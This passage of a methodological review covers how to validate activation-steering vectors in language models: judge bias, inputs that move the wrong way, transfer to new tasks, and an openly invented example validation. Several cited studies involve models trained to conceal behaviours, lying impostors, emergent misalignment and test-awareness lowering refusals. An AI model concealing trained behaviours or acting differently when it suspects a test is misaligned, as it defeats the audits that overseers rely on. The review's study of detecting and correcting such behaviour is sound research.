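A language model that scores the answers can track the same wrong property as the vector. Suppose the honest examples often contain phrases such as "to be candid" and the dishonest ones don't. Steering then makes such phrases more common. If the judge also treats them as signs of honesty, its score rises even when the answers contain as many falsehoods as before. The risk is greatest when one model both writes the examples and judges the results, because the same association between phrasing and honesty can then affect both the vector and the scores. Hiding which answers are steered, as Raj did, doesn't help, since the phrases are still in the text.

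One check is to change only the style of an answer. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) studies judges' biases by having a language model add transitional phrases, an academic-looking citation or scholarly wording to an answer. A steering researcher could similarly add candid-sounding phrases to unsteered answers without changing what they assert. If steering raises the honesty score by 20 points and the phrases alone raise it by 15, style could explain most of the gain.

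The judge can also score the opposite property. To select a judge of writing style, *APM* (2026) has each candidate judge score how well a response follows a principle and, separately, how well it avoids that principle. The correlation between the two scores should be near −1, and a correlation near 0 suggests that the judge confuses the two. If steered answers score higher on both honesty and evasiveness, the judge is probably responding to something else.

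A second judge helps only if it has different biases. Xu and Sun checked that their main judge gave no credit for naming a theory without applying it. They then had a judge from another model family rescore some of the answers. Its scores led to the same conclusions about specificity, but the two judges' Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for their utilitarian scores. Without human ratings, it is hard to tell which judge was more accurate.

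Human ratings can change the conclusion. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which steers a model's persona, reports that its judge agreed with people. Luo and colleagues required their judge to reach 0.80 on a measure of agreement with three human raters, but it reached only 0.56. According to the raters, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and did no harm when the user was right. For Qwen, the gain was under 2 points. The probability scores had instead favoured Qwen, which produced the only one of the four cases to pass. A judge also has to agree with people on steered answers, not only on ordinary ones.

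### Does an engineer need specificity?

An engineer may reply that the mechanism doesn't matter, because users of a customer-service model benefit from fewer falsehoods whether the steering vector encodes honesty or caution. This is a good defence if the engineer has measured falsehoods directly, on the kinds of question the model will get, and has also measured side effects such as unhelpful answers. The engineer is then claiming only that steering with this vector reduces falsehoods in this setting.

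An engineer who wants only the behaviour should also try simpler methods. In Yuan and Vlachos's comparison, adding a constant to one logit worked as well as their steering vector. A written instruction worked far better than Xu and Sun's vectors.

The defence covers only the conditions tested. The vector that scored 100% on contradictions ruined the answers to valid entailments, which someone who knew that it pushed towards a label could have predicted. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) report that steering largely preserved related behaviours on ordinary inputs but consistently failed to when the inputs changed. The defence also fails when the user has asked for the property itself. For example, a user who asks for Kantian advice hasn't received it if the model gives general moral reasoning.

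When researchers use steering to measure something, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests in ordinary use, they need to know which property the vector changed. Suppose they suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and refusals fall from 90% to 60%. The vector might also weaken refusal directly, which is the overlap that Feng and colleagues warned about. In that case, the true figure for ordinary use could still be 90%. Measuring the steered model more carefully can't settle this, because the unknown is what the unsteered model does when it doesn't suspect a test. Researchers could instead compare the vector with one for general compliance, built in the same way. If the compliance vector lowers refusals just as much while the model still recognises the test, the fall to 60% is poor evidence about ordinary use.

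## Do steering effects hold outside the data that produced the direction?

Researchers usually first test a steering vector on new questions from the dataset used to derive it. These questions share that dataset's confounds, and even on them, steering can work well on average while having the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this problem input by input. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets. Most covered personas and attitudes, and the others included sycophancy and truthfulness. Each question offered two answers, one of which matched the target behaviour. The steering vector was the mean difference in activations between matching and non-matching answers.

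For each question, Tan and colleagues measured the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The slope of the line is the question's steerability. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

In several datasets, nearly half of the inputs had negative slopes, and steerability varied widely even in the datasets that steered best. Averaging the slopes hides these differences. If 60 of 100 questions have a slope of 2 and the other 40 have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, and a researcher who reported only the average would describe the vector as effective.

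The labels on the answers explain part of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomised them so that the matching answer was A as often as B and, in datasets with "Yes" and "No" answers, "Yes" as often as "No". This should have removed the labels' contribution to the vector. The models were still easier to steer towards the matching answer when it had a particular label, though which label differed between datasets. Suppose steering raises the preference for the matching answer by 0.3 and the preference for "Yes" by 1. The slope is then 1.3 when the matching answer is "Yes" and −0.7 when it is "No", so half of the inputs move the wrong way although the average is positive. The labels accounted for much of the variance in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

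Tan and colleagues also applied the vectors under new prompts, with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. If steering worked well on a dataset under the original prompts, it usually did under the new ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. A rank correlation only compares the order of the datasets, so it would be 1 even if every effect had halved. The effects were weaker on average under the new prompts, particularly in Qwen. The more a new prompt changed the unsteered model's behaviour, the less well the vectors tended to transfer. This is a problem because people often steer a model to get behaviour that it doesn't normally show. The questions still came from the same datasets, so these tests cover new instructions but not new tasks.

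### Agreement between the training examples

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of this variation in 36 datasets of the same kind. Steering moved about a third of the samples the wrong way, from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. They tried seven ways of prompting the model for training examples, and none was clearly best. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

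The datasets differed in how well their examples agreed. Each pair of answers gives one activation difference $\delta_i$, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. If all $N$ differences have the same length $r$, their average cosine with $v$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\delta_i \cdot v}{r\,\|v\|} = \frac{\|v\|}{r}.$$

A vector much shorter than the differences averaged to produce it is therefore a warning sign. For example, the differences $(4, 3)$ and $(4, -3)$ both have length 5 and average to $(4, 0)$, so each has a cosine of 0.8 with the average. The differences $(1.4, 4.8)$ and $(1.4, -4.8)$ also have length 5, but they average to $(1.4, 0)$, and the cosine is only 0.28. In the second case, the answers in each pair differ mainly in the second number, but with opposite signs, so averaging removes most of what distinguishes them.

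Braun and colleagues found that datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way, as did datasets with a larger $d'$. More examples would probably not have helped the worst datasets much, because Braun reports in his thesis that for most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs.

Braun's explanation is that a single direction is too simple for behaviours the model represents nonlinearly. This is plausible, but the examples might also disagree because a dataset groups several behaviours under one name. High agreement doesn't rule out a confound, since the pairs can differ consistently in length as well as in honesty. Agreement and separation help predict how reliably a vector will act on similar questions, but whether it will work on a new task is a broader question.

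### One honesty direction in four new settings

Herbster and colleagues, whose selective steering methods appeared in the section on histograms, provide the strongest evidence that steering effects transfer to new tasks. Their training data had 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake at work, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

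One honesty direction, derived from Llama-3.3-70B's own responses to these prompts, was used in four settings. The AuditBench ranges cover two groups of models, and the steered range covers both methods.

| Test | Source of the dishonesty | Measure | No steering | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Prompts that press the model to contradict its beliefs | Honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
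| Among Us | A game in which impostors have to lie to win | Wins for the impostors' opponents | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench | Training to conceal a behaviour | Concealed behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| Emergent misalignment | Training on risky financial data | Honest answers on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

Much of this evidence is independent of the training data, as none of the tests is about confessing a mistake at work. On MASK, the researchers kept the layer and strengths they had chosen on their own scenarios, so they didn't tune the method to the benchmark. Constant steering also reached 77.1% on MASK, so the gain doesn't depend on the selective methods. The rules of Among Us determine who wins, so no judge model is needed. AuditBench's creators know what each model conceals because they trained the behaviour into it. Herbster and colleagues also saw gains on MASK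 and Among Us with a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, although the best layer was different.

Some tests give stronger evidence of generalization than others. MASK is the most similar to the training data, because the prompts in both push the model to mislead. A vector that made the model ignore such prompts would do well on MASK whether or not it represented honesty in general.

The test on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, also used MASK and has the same weakness. Steering raised the retrained model's honesty to 79.4%. In the same experiment, the ordinary model scored 56.3% without steering and 81.2% with it. The vector therefore still worked after retraining, but this doesn't show that it reversed the effects of retraining. The rate of misaligned answers is a better measure of that. Retraining raised this rate from 0% to 40.7%, and steering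 lowered it only to 24.2% with target projection and 20.8% with mirror projection.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that the retraining did not rotate the honesty direction. Successful steering can't establish this, because even after a 60-degree rotation, a push along the old direction would still move activations half as far along the new one. Extracting a new direction from the retrained model and comparing it with the old one would show whether the direction had rotated.

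In Among Us, the researchers steered only the two impostors. Impostors can also lose by playing badly, so a higher win rate for the crewmates need not mean that the impostors were more honest. At this strength, target projection lowered the model's scores on all three capability benchmarks, with the large drop on MMLU mentioned earlier, although the researchers argue that their methods leave the model's abilities intact. Mirror projection kept the MMLU score within about 3 points of the unsteered model's, so its increase in the crewmates' win rate, from 49% to 80%, is better evidence of honesty.

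AuditBench best tests whether the vector does more than make the model disobey a deceptive prompt, because its models were trained to conceal their behaviours. An AI investigator can steer the model while questioning it. With the benchmark's own honesty vector, the investigator found only 35–39% of the concealed behaviours, slightly fewer than without steering. Access to a steering tool therefore doesn't explain the rise to about 85%. Herbster and colleagues credit both their training data and their selective methods, but they changed both at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

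In these four tests on Llama, the researchers compared their vector with no steering and, in AuditBench, also with the older tool. They didn't compare it with a random vector of equal size or with a rival direction, such as one for caution. The lack of these controls matters most for AuditBench, where any large enough steering vector might disrupt the trained concealment.

The researchers checked the judge that had scored honesty on their own scenarios against a separate measure of textual similarity. By that measure, steered answers most resembled honest ones at about the same layers where the judge gave its highest scores. The researchers take this as a sign of a genuine shift in the model's representations. It is good evidence that the text changed, but comparing texts can't show what changed inside the model. They also had the judge choose between pairs of answers, with similar results,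 but a bias in the judge could affect both its scores and its choices.

### A changed judgement without changed behaviour

Bajwa and Poesio found much weaker transfer in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They steered it towards deception, sycophancy, and treating a situation as high-stakes, and measured the effect in two ways. In one test, the model read a transcript and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the assistant had been deceptive. They steered only the transcript's tokens. They divided the change in the model's answer by the natural gap in its answers between transcripts with and without the behaviour, so a shift of 1 covers the whole gap. In the other test, the steered model wrote a reply, and another language model scored it from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

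The table shows results for mean-difference directions, with a push twice the distance between the class averages. The AUROC measures how well the same kind of direction works as a detector.

| Behaviour | Test data | AUROC | Shift in yes-or-no answer | Judge's score, unsteered | Judge's score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Same source as training | 1.000 | 1.53 | Not scored | Not scored |
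| Deception | AI Liar | 0.992 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Deception | Role-play | 0.654 | 0.35 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| High stakes | Same source as training | 0.962 | 1.57 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| High stakes | Real conversations | 0.737 | 1.34 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer, and only the system prompt determines whether it is a lie. The direction detected deception there almost perfectly, but steering with it hardly changed the model's judgement. A direction can therefore work as a detector on new data even when steering with it has little effect there.

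On real conversations, steering moved the model's judgement of the stakes by more than the natural gap, but its replies' score rose by only 0.7 points. A change that small could be noise, because there were 24 replies per condition and nobody had checked the judge against human ratings.

The sycophancy results show why it is risky to rely on one strength and one measure. The researchers tested the mean-difference direction on arithmetic questions, a subject missing from the training data. At strength 1, the judge's sycophancy score rose from 1.0 to 9.4, but the model's yes-or-no answer moved in the opposite direction by 0.92 of the natural gap, and the coherence of its replies fell from 8.2 to 4.2 out of 10. At strength 2, the coherence and sycophancy scores both fell to 1.0.

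These results are compatible with those of Herbster and colleagues, who used a model about nine times as large and tried to stop it from lying. Bajwa and Poesio tried to make a model behave worse. Herbster and colleagues also picked the layer where steering most improved the judged replies, while Bajwa and Poesio picked the layers with the largest effect on the yes-or-no answer. Other layers might have changed their model's replies more, so a failure to transfer doesn't by itself show that a direction is useless.

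### Effects on other behaviours

A vector can work on every new task and still change behaviour nobody meant to change. SteeringSafety, a 2025 benchmark first released as SteeringControl, tests for such side effects with 17 safety datasets. Herbster and colleagues cite its finding that steering one behaviour often alters others. They point out that the benchmark doesn't check whether the steered text stays coherent, so general damage could explain some of those changes.

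Some side effects appear only in longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 five-turn conversations in which a simulated user kept asking about a failure that the model was supposed to hide. All three of their methods kept the answers about as honest as those of a model told to be honest, but the model repeated itself more under constant steering than under the selective methods.

### Predicting whether steering will work

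Because results vary so much, it would help to know in advance which attempts will succeed. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to answering like a lawyer. They used 50 prompts and many steering strengths, generating 1.4 million answers. Another language model labelled an answer under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer no longer made sense, and successful otherwise. Its labels agreed well with human raters' labels on a sample of 600 answers (kappa 0.83).

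Only 11% to 23% of the answers were successful, depending on the model and the type of vector, but these averages include answers from many steering strengths that were too low or too high. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts. This fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that steerability depends mostly on the dataset.

To predict the outcome, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write up to six tokens and then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model. At a later layer, the two activations differ by the steering vector carried over from the earlier layer, plus the response of the layers in between. The predictor, a collection of small decision trees, uses quantities such as the length of this difference and its cosine similarity with the steering vector.

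The researchers scored the predictor by macro-F1. For each of the three outcomes, the F1 score combines the share of cases that the predictor finds with the share of its predictions that are right. Macro-F1 is the average of the three, and here 100 is perfect. These are the ranges over the three models for mean-difference vectors:

| Information used | Known concepts, new prompts | New concepts |
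|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.6–81.0 | 68.8–72.4 |
| Only the geometry of steered and unsteered activations | 74.2–75.8 | 71.5–72.4 |
| Only the vector's length and the steering strength | 68.0–78.1 | 52.0–64.1 |

Fan and colleagues also tried a simpler predictor, a linear probe that reads one steered activation at one token and layer. At the best position, it did about as well as the full predictor on known concepts but lost 9 to 13 points on new ones. The best position varied by model.

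They conclude that their predictor copes better with new concepts. This is clear for steering vectors that came from probes, where the full predictor lost only 3 to 6 points. But for mean-difference vectors it lost 7 to 12 points, hardly better than the single-activation probe. The version that used only the geometry lost 2 to 4 points. This is likely because a steered activation also contains the concept itself, so a probe can learn which concepts tend to succeed, but that doesn't help with a new concept. The geometry describes how the model responds to steering, whatever the concept is.

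The predictor is useful for choosing a steering strength. Trying up to 20 of the strengths it ranked highest succeeded about 98% as often as trying all 45, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It is better at detecting broken text than at recognising success. It identified 87% to 93% of over-steered answers, but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful ones as under-steered. It can't validate a claim about honesty, because "successful" here only means that the text shows the concept and still makes sense.

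### What success on a new task rules out

A confound found only in the training data can't explain success on a task where it is absent. If the vector from Herbster and colleagues had encoded only the phrases people use to admit a mistake at work, it should have been little help to an investigator looking for concealed behaviour. Their results are strong evidence against such narrow explanations.

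A broader explanation, that the vector makes a model volunteer whatever it knows, is consistent with all four tests. The vector might have this effect because the honest answer in the training scenarios discloses the mistake and the dishonest one withholds it. A model that volunteered what it knew would give away an impostor, expose a concealed behaviour and give more true answers on MASK. To separate disclosure from honesty, a researcher could give the model a password and a legitimate reason to keep it secret. An honest model can refuse to share the password without lying. If the steered model reveals it, the vector promotes disclosure, though it may also promote honesty.

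Passing that test wouldn't show how the vector makes the model more honest. The vector might strengthen the model's representation of honesty, weaken an intention to deceive, or block a later step that turns that intention into a false answer. Any of these would make the model more honest in all four settings and in a fifth of the same kind.

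## How is a full validation run from start to finish?

A full validation combines the tests from the earlier sections, and the team running it has to make many of its decisions before seeing any results. The study described here and its numbers are invented.

A team claims that adding an honesty vector to a chat model makes it more honest. Each test scenario gives the model a fact and a reason to hide it. In one, the model is selling a used car, its instructions mention an accident, and a buyer asks about the car's history. The team writes five versions of each scenario, with different names, facts and wording, and treats the five as one family. Without steering, about 30% of the model's answers contain a falsehood. The team decides that a reduction to 20% would be worthwhile. It writes down this target, the tests it will run and the results that would count against the claim.

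Luo and colleagues did something similar in their audit of an anti-flattery vector. They fixed the statistical tests, stopping rules and access to each part of the data before seeing the corresponding outputs, and they kept the records of failed runs. They also ran a positive control, a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, which passed all their specificity tests in both models. If it had failed, a subtler vector's failure on the same tests would have been weak evidence against that vector.

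### Four sets of prompts

The team divides the families into four sets:

1. The direction set supplies the honest and dishonest examples for the steering vector.
2. The selection set decides the layer and strength.
3. The classifier set is for fitting the held-out classifier and checking that it can tell natural lies from true answers.
4. The test set stays unused until everything else is fixed.

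All five versions of a scenario go into the same set, so that the test set contains no near-copies of earlier prompts. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) split their data this way in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, keeping every example about the same behaviour in the same setting together. The classifier set should also come from a different source, with length and format balanced.

Merging any two of the sets lets information leak between them:

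| Sets merged | What leaks |
|---|---|
| Direction and selection | The team favours settings that suit accidents of the examples behind the vector. |
| Direction and classifier | The held-out classifier learns the same accidents as the source classifier, so their agreement means less. |
| Direction and test | The vector fits peculiarities of the test prompts and works better on them than on new ones. |
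| Selection and classifier | The chosen setting and the classifier reflect the same accidents. If the team also selects by the classifier's score, the classifier is no longer held out. |
| Selection and test | The winning setting's result includes the luck that made it win. |
| Classifier and test | The classifier has already seen the labels of the test answers, so it looks more accurate than it is. |

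### Choosing the layer and strength

The team could try 20 layers at five strengths each, which makes 100 settings. If none of them has any effect and the team tests each one for a reduction in falsehoods at the 5% level, about five will pass by chance on average. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the number will vary more than it would for 100 independent tests, but the average will be the same.

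The best setting will also look better than it is. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this for systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the best version. If true effects and measurement errors are normally distributed and independent, the best of $K$ options is overstated on average by

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}},$$

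where $e$ is the standard deviation of the errors, $s$ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 options, $\kappa_K$ is about 2.5.

With 50 selection prompts and a falsehood rate of 30%, $e$ is about 6.5 percentage points. If no setting works, the best one will still appear to lower the rate by about 16 points, from 30% to 14%. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best setting will look about 21 points better than the average one, and 13 of those points will be due to luck. These figures would be somewhat smaller if neighbouring layers had similar errors.

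Hu and Tang measured the problem in loops where the model rewrote its instructions over up to 20 rounds. With 16 selection items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

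One remedy is to fix the layer and strength in advance. Gao, Peng and colleagues did this in their main experiment, using the layer nearest to 75% of each model's depth and a strength of 0.8. The risk is that the vector may work well at a setting the team never tries.

The training data can also guide the choice of layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared a full search of 22 layers and five strengths with a search of only the layer that had the largest $d'$ in the training data, which reduced the number of steered runs from 110 to five. On multiple-choice questions, the smaller search achieved a median of 83% of the full search's improvement. Trying the three layers with the largest $d'$ took 15 runs and achieved 97%. The shortcut sometimes missed a much better layer. For hallucination in Llama, it raised the rate of matching answers from 36% to 48%, while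 the full search reached 80%. The test sets had only 50 questions, so individual results like this are imprecise.

A shorter search also reduces the winner's curse. With five options, $\kappa_K$ is about 1.16, so if no setting works, the best-scoring one will still appear to lower the falsehood rate by about 8 points instead of 16.

However the team searches, it should confirm the winner once on the test set. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which studies how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones, follows this rule by choosing the layer and direction on half of its entities and reporting results on the other half. If the winner fails, the team can't test the runner-up on the same set and treat the result as a first attempt.

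The alternative is to test all 100 settings on the test set and correct for the number of tests. With a simple correction, each setting has to pass at the 0.05% level, which takes about 2.4 times as many prompts for the same power. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, applies a slightly less strict correction to every comparison, including any the user might prefer not to report.

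*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on real steering data. It compares vectors from the last token of a prompt that requests a behaviour with vectors averaged over answers that show it. The main results use the best score from a search over layers and strengths, and the prompt vectors' success rates were higher by 21.7, 31.3 and 30.5 points in three models. When the settings were chosen on some questions and tested on others, the advantages were 19.8, 28.7 and 28.1 points. Reporting the best score therefore inflated the advantages only slightly, probably because both kinds of vector benefited from the search. In a comparison with an unsteered model, only the steered model would benefit, since the unsteered model has no settings to choose.

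### How many prompts the test needs

The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each condition uses different, independent prompts, it needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8]}{(0.3 - 0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

prompts per condition. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With only 50 prompts per condition, the same test would reliably detect only a fall from 30% to about 9%.

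The team usually needs fewer prompts if it uses the same ones with and without steering. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question, because some questions are harder than others for both models. Suppose steering turns false answers into true ones on 15% of prompts and does the reverse on 5%. The rate of false answers still falls by 10 points, but the variance of the differences is $0.15 + 0.05 - 0.10^2 = 0.19$. Replacing the 0.37 in square brackets above with 0.19 gives about 150 prompts. If prompts that got false answers without steering were no more likely than others to get them with steering, using the same prompts would not help and the team would still need 290.

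These calculations assume independent prompts, but the five versions of a scenario are likely to get similar answers. If the differences within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, a test with $m$ prompts per family needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many prompts. With five prompts per family and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 2.2, so the team needs 330 prompts in 66 families.

Adding new scenarios is better than adding versions of the same ones. If versions within a family have a correlation of 0.3, 30 families can never provide more information than $30/0.3 = 100$ independent prompts, however many versions each contains. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, ran each of its 36 tasks 13 times. Correlation between runs reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and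 outcome, so in the worst case 13 runs of a task provided little more information than one.

The confidence interval has to account for families too. The team draws 66 families at random with replacement, keeps all five prompts from each, and recalculates the change in the falsehood rate. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For a fall of 10 points, the interval would run from about 3 to 17 points. Resampling individual prompts would give 5 to 15, which is too narrow because versions of one scenario aren't separate evidence. Miller found that accounting for groups made the standard error about three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.1 times as large on another.

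### Running the final test

The team now runs five kinds of condition on the 330 test prompts:

- no steering
- the honesty vector
- 19 random vectors of the same length
- a rival vector for caution, built in the same way
- ablation of the honesty direction, without steering

It uses the same rule to choose the caution vector's layer and strength on the selection set, because a badly tuned comparison vector is easy to beat.

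The number of random vectors limits how strong the evidence can be. If the honesty vector beats all 19, the p-value is $1/20 = 0.05$, the smallest possible value. Luo and colleagues' first screen used 100 control vectors of each of three kinds. After correction, its smallest possible p-value was about 0.03, so no result could have met their 1% threshold. Their confirmatory test used 320 of each kind.

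The team then feeds all the saved answers to the unsteered model and applies the source and held-out classifiers to its activations. The team also checks the thresholds and score scales (see the section on calibration) and tests the steered model on ordinary questions for side effects (see the section on specificity). People label a sample of the steered answers to check the judge.

The honesty vector lowers the falsehood rate from 30% to 20%, and no random vector lowers it below 27%. The held-out classifier's average score rises by 40% of the natural gap between lies and true answers. Removing the direction raises the falsehood rate to 41%. But the caution vector also lowers the rate, to 23%, and the 3-point difference between the two vectors has an interval from −4 to 10. The team can conclude that its vector reduces falsehoods in scenarios like these, but not yet that the reason is honesty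 rather than caution.

### Two real designs

Two 2026 studies of tool use carry out different parts of this design. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) steer models to call an external tool, such as a calculator, when a request needs one. They compute the vectors on a calibration set, fit probes on a training set, choose the layer and strength on a validation set and keep a separate test set. They detect tool calls with a fixed parser, so they don't need a judge for this.

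In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, steering raised the rate of tool calls from 11% to 35% on prompts that needed one and lowered it from 15% to 5% on prompts that didn't. The rates imply 96 prompts of each kind, so unnecessary calls fell from 14 to 5. With a random vector, the model called a tool on 10% of the prompts that needed it and 8% of the others.

ASA has no held-out classifier for the steered activations. It uses a probe to choose whether to add the vector, subtract it or do nothing, so the probe is part of the intervention. ASA reports no confidence intervals. For a Llama model, the main table gives each domain's best result from a range of strengths. If those results came from the test prompts, the same prompts were used both to choose the strength and to test it. In a test with mismatched components, the Qwen model made 43% of the necessary tool calls, more than with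 the full method, but named the right tool less often. The domain-specific vectors may matter more for choosing a tool than for deciding to use one.

*Therefore I am. I Think* tests whether steering can reverse a model's decision about calling a tool. For each combination of model, benchmark and steering direction, it uses 100 prompts that were not used to train the probe or compute the vector. It reports results for every strength tested, not only the best one. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B called no tools on any of the 100 prompts without steering, but it called a tool on 16, 38 and 62 of them as the steering strength increased.

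The study chose these prompts based on the model's original decisions, so some decisions might have changed on a second run even without steering. A vector for an unrelated true-or-false decision is a useful control because it changed none of them. However, the paper describes adding this vector only during generation, while the main vector was also active as the model read the prompt, so the control may have been weaker.

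The study doesn't report confidence intervals for the flip rates. If the prompts are independent, a rate of 62 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 71%. The study also doesn't use a held-out classifier on the steered activations, run an ablation, or test a rival vector for a neighbouring property, such as a general willingness to act.

### What to keep on a small budget

The full search takes 10,000 of the invented study's roughly 17,600 answers, because it tries 100 settings on 50 prompts for both the honesty and caution vectors. The final test takes 1,320 answers for the four main conditions and 6,270 for the random vectors. The team can reduce the total to about 3,100 by choosing the layer by $d'$ and testing the random vectors on only one prompt per family. This makes the comparison with random vectors less sensitive, but the main comparison keeps all its prompts.

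The team should always keep the separate test set, the fixed setting and the resampling by family, because they cost little and the other results are hard to trust without them. If the team only wants to claim fewer falsehoods, it can omit the classifiers, ablation and rival vector, but it still needs random vectors to show that this direction matters. For a claim about honesty, the held-out classifier and the rival vector should take priority over ablation, because a failed ablation is hard to interpret. If money is still short, testing fewer conditions is better than testing all of them on too few prompts.

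The table below gives the strongest claim that each pattern of results supports. The claims hold only if the classifiers read saved text through the unsteered model, the held-out classifier has qualified, the steered text remains coherent, and any change in behaviour exceeds the effect of random vectors. "No" means that the interval excludes any change large enough to matter. A dash means that the result doesn't affect the claim or the team didn't run the test. A rival is "weaker" only if the data show a clear difference.

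| Source classifier moves | Held-out classifier moves | Behaviour changes | Removal changes behaviour | Rival direction | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | — | — | — | — | The edit changed something that the source classifier measures. |
| Yes | No | No | — | — | The edit had no important effect on the property, as the held-out classifier measures it, or on the behaviour. |
| Yes | Yes | No | — | — | The change extends beyond the source classifier, but it doesn't affect this behaviour. |
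| Yes | No | Yes | — | Weaker | This vector changes the behaviour more than the rival does, probably by a route other than the claimed property. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes or no | As strong | This vector changes the behaviour, but either property could explain the effect. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weaker | The direction can control the behaviour and fits the claimed property better than the rival, but the model may not normally rely on it. |
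| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weaker | In the conditions tested, the direction can control the behaviour, the model seems to depend on it, and the claimed property is the best-supported explanation. |
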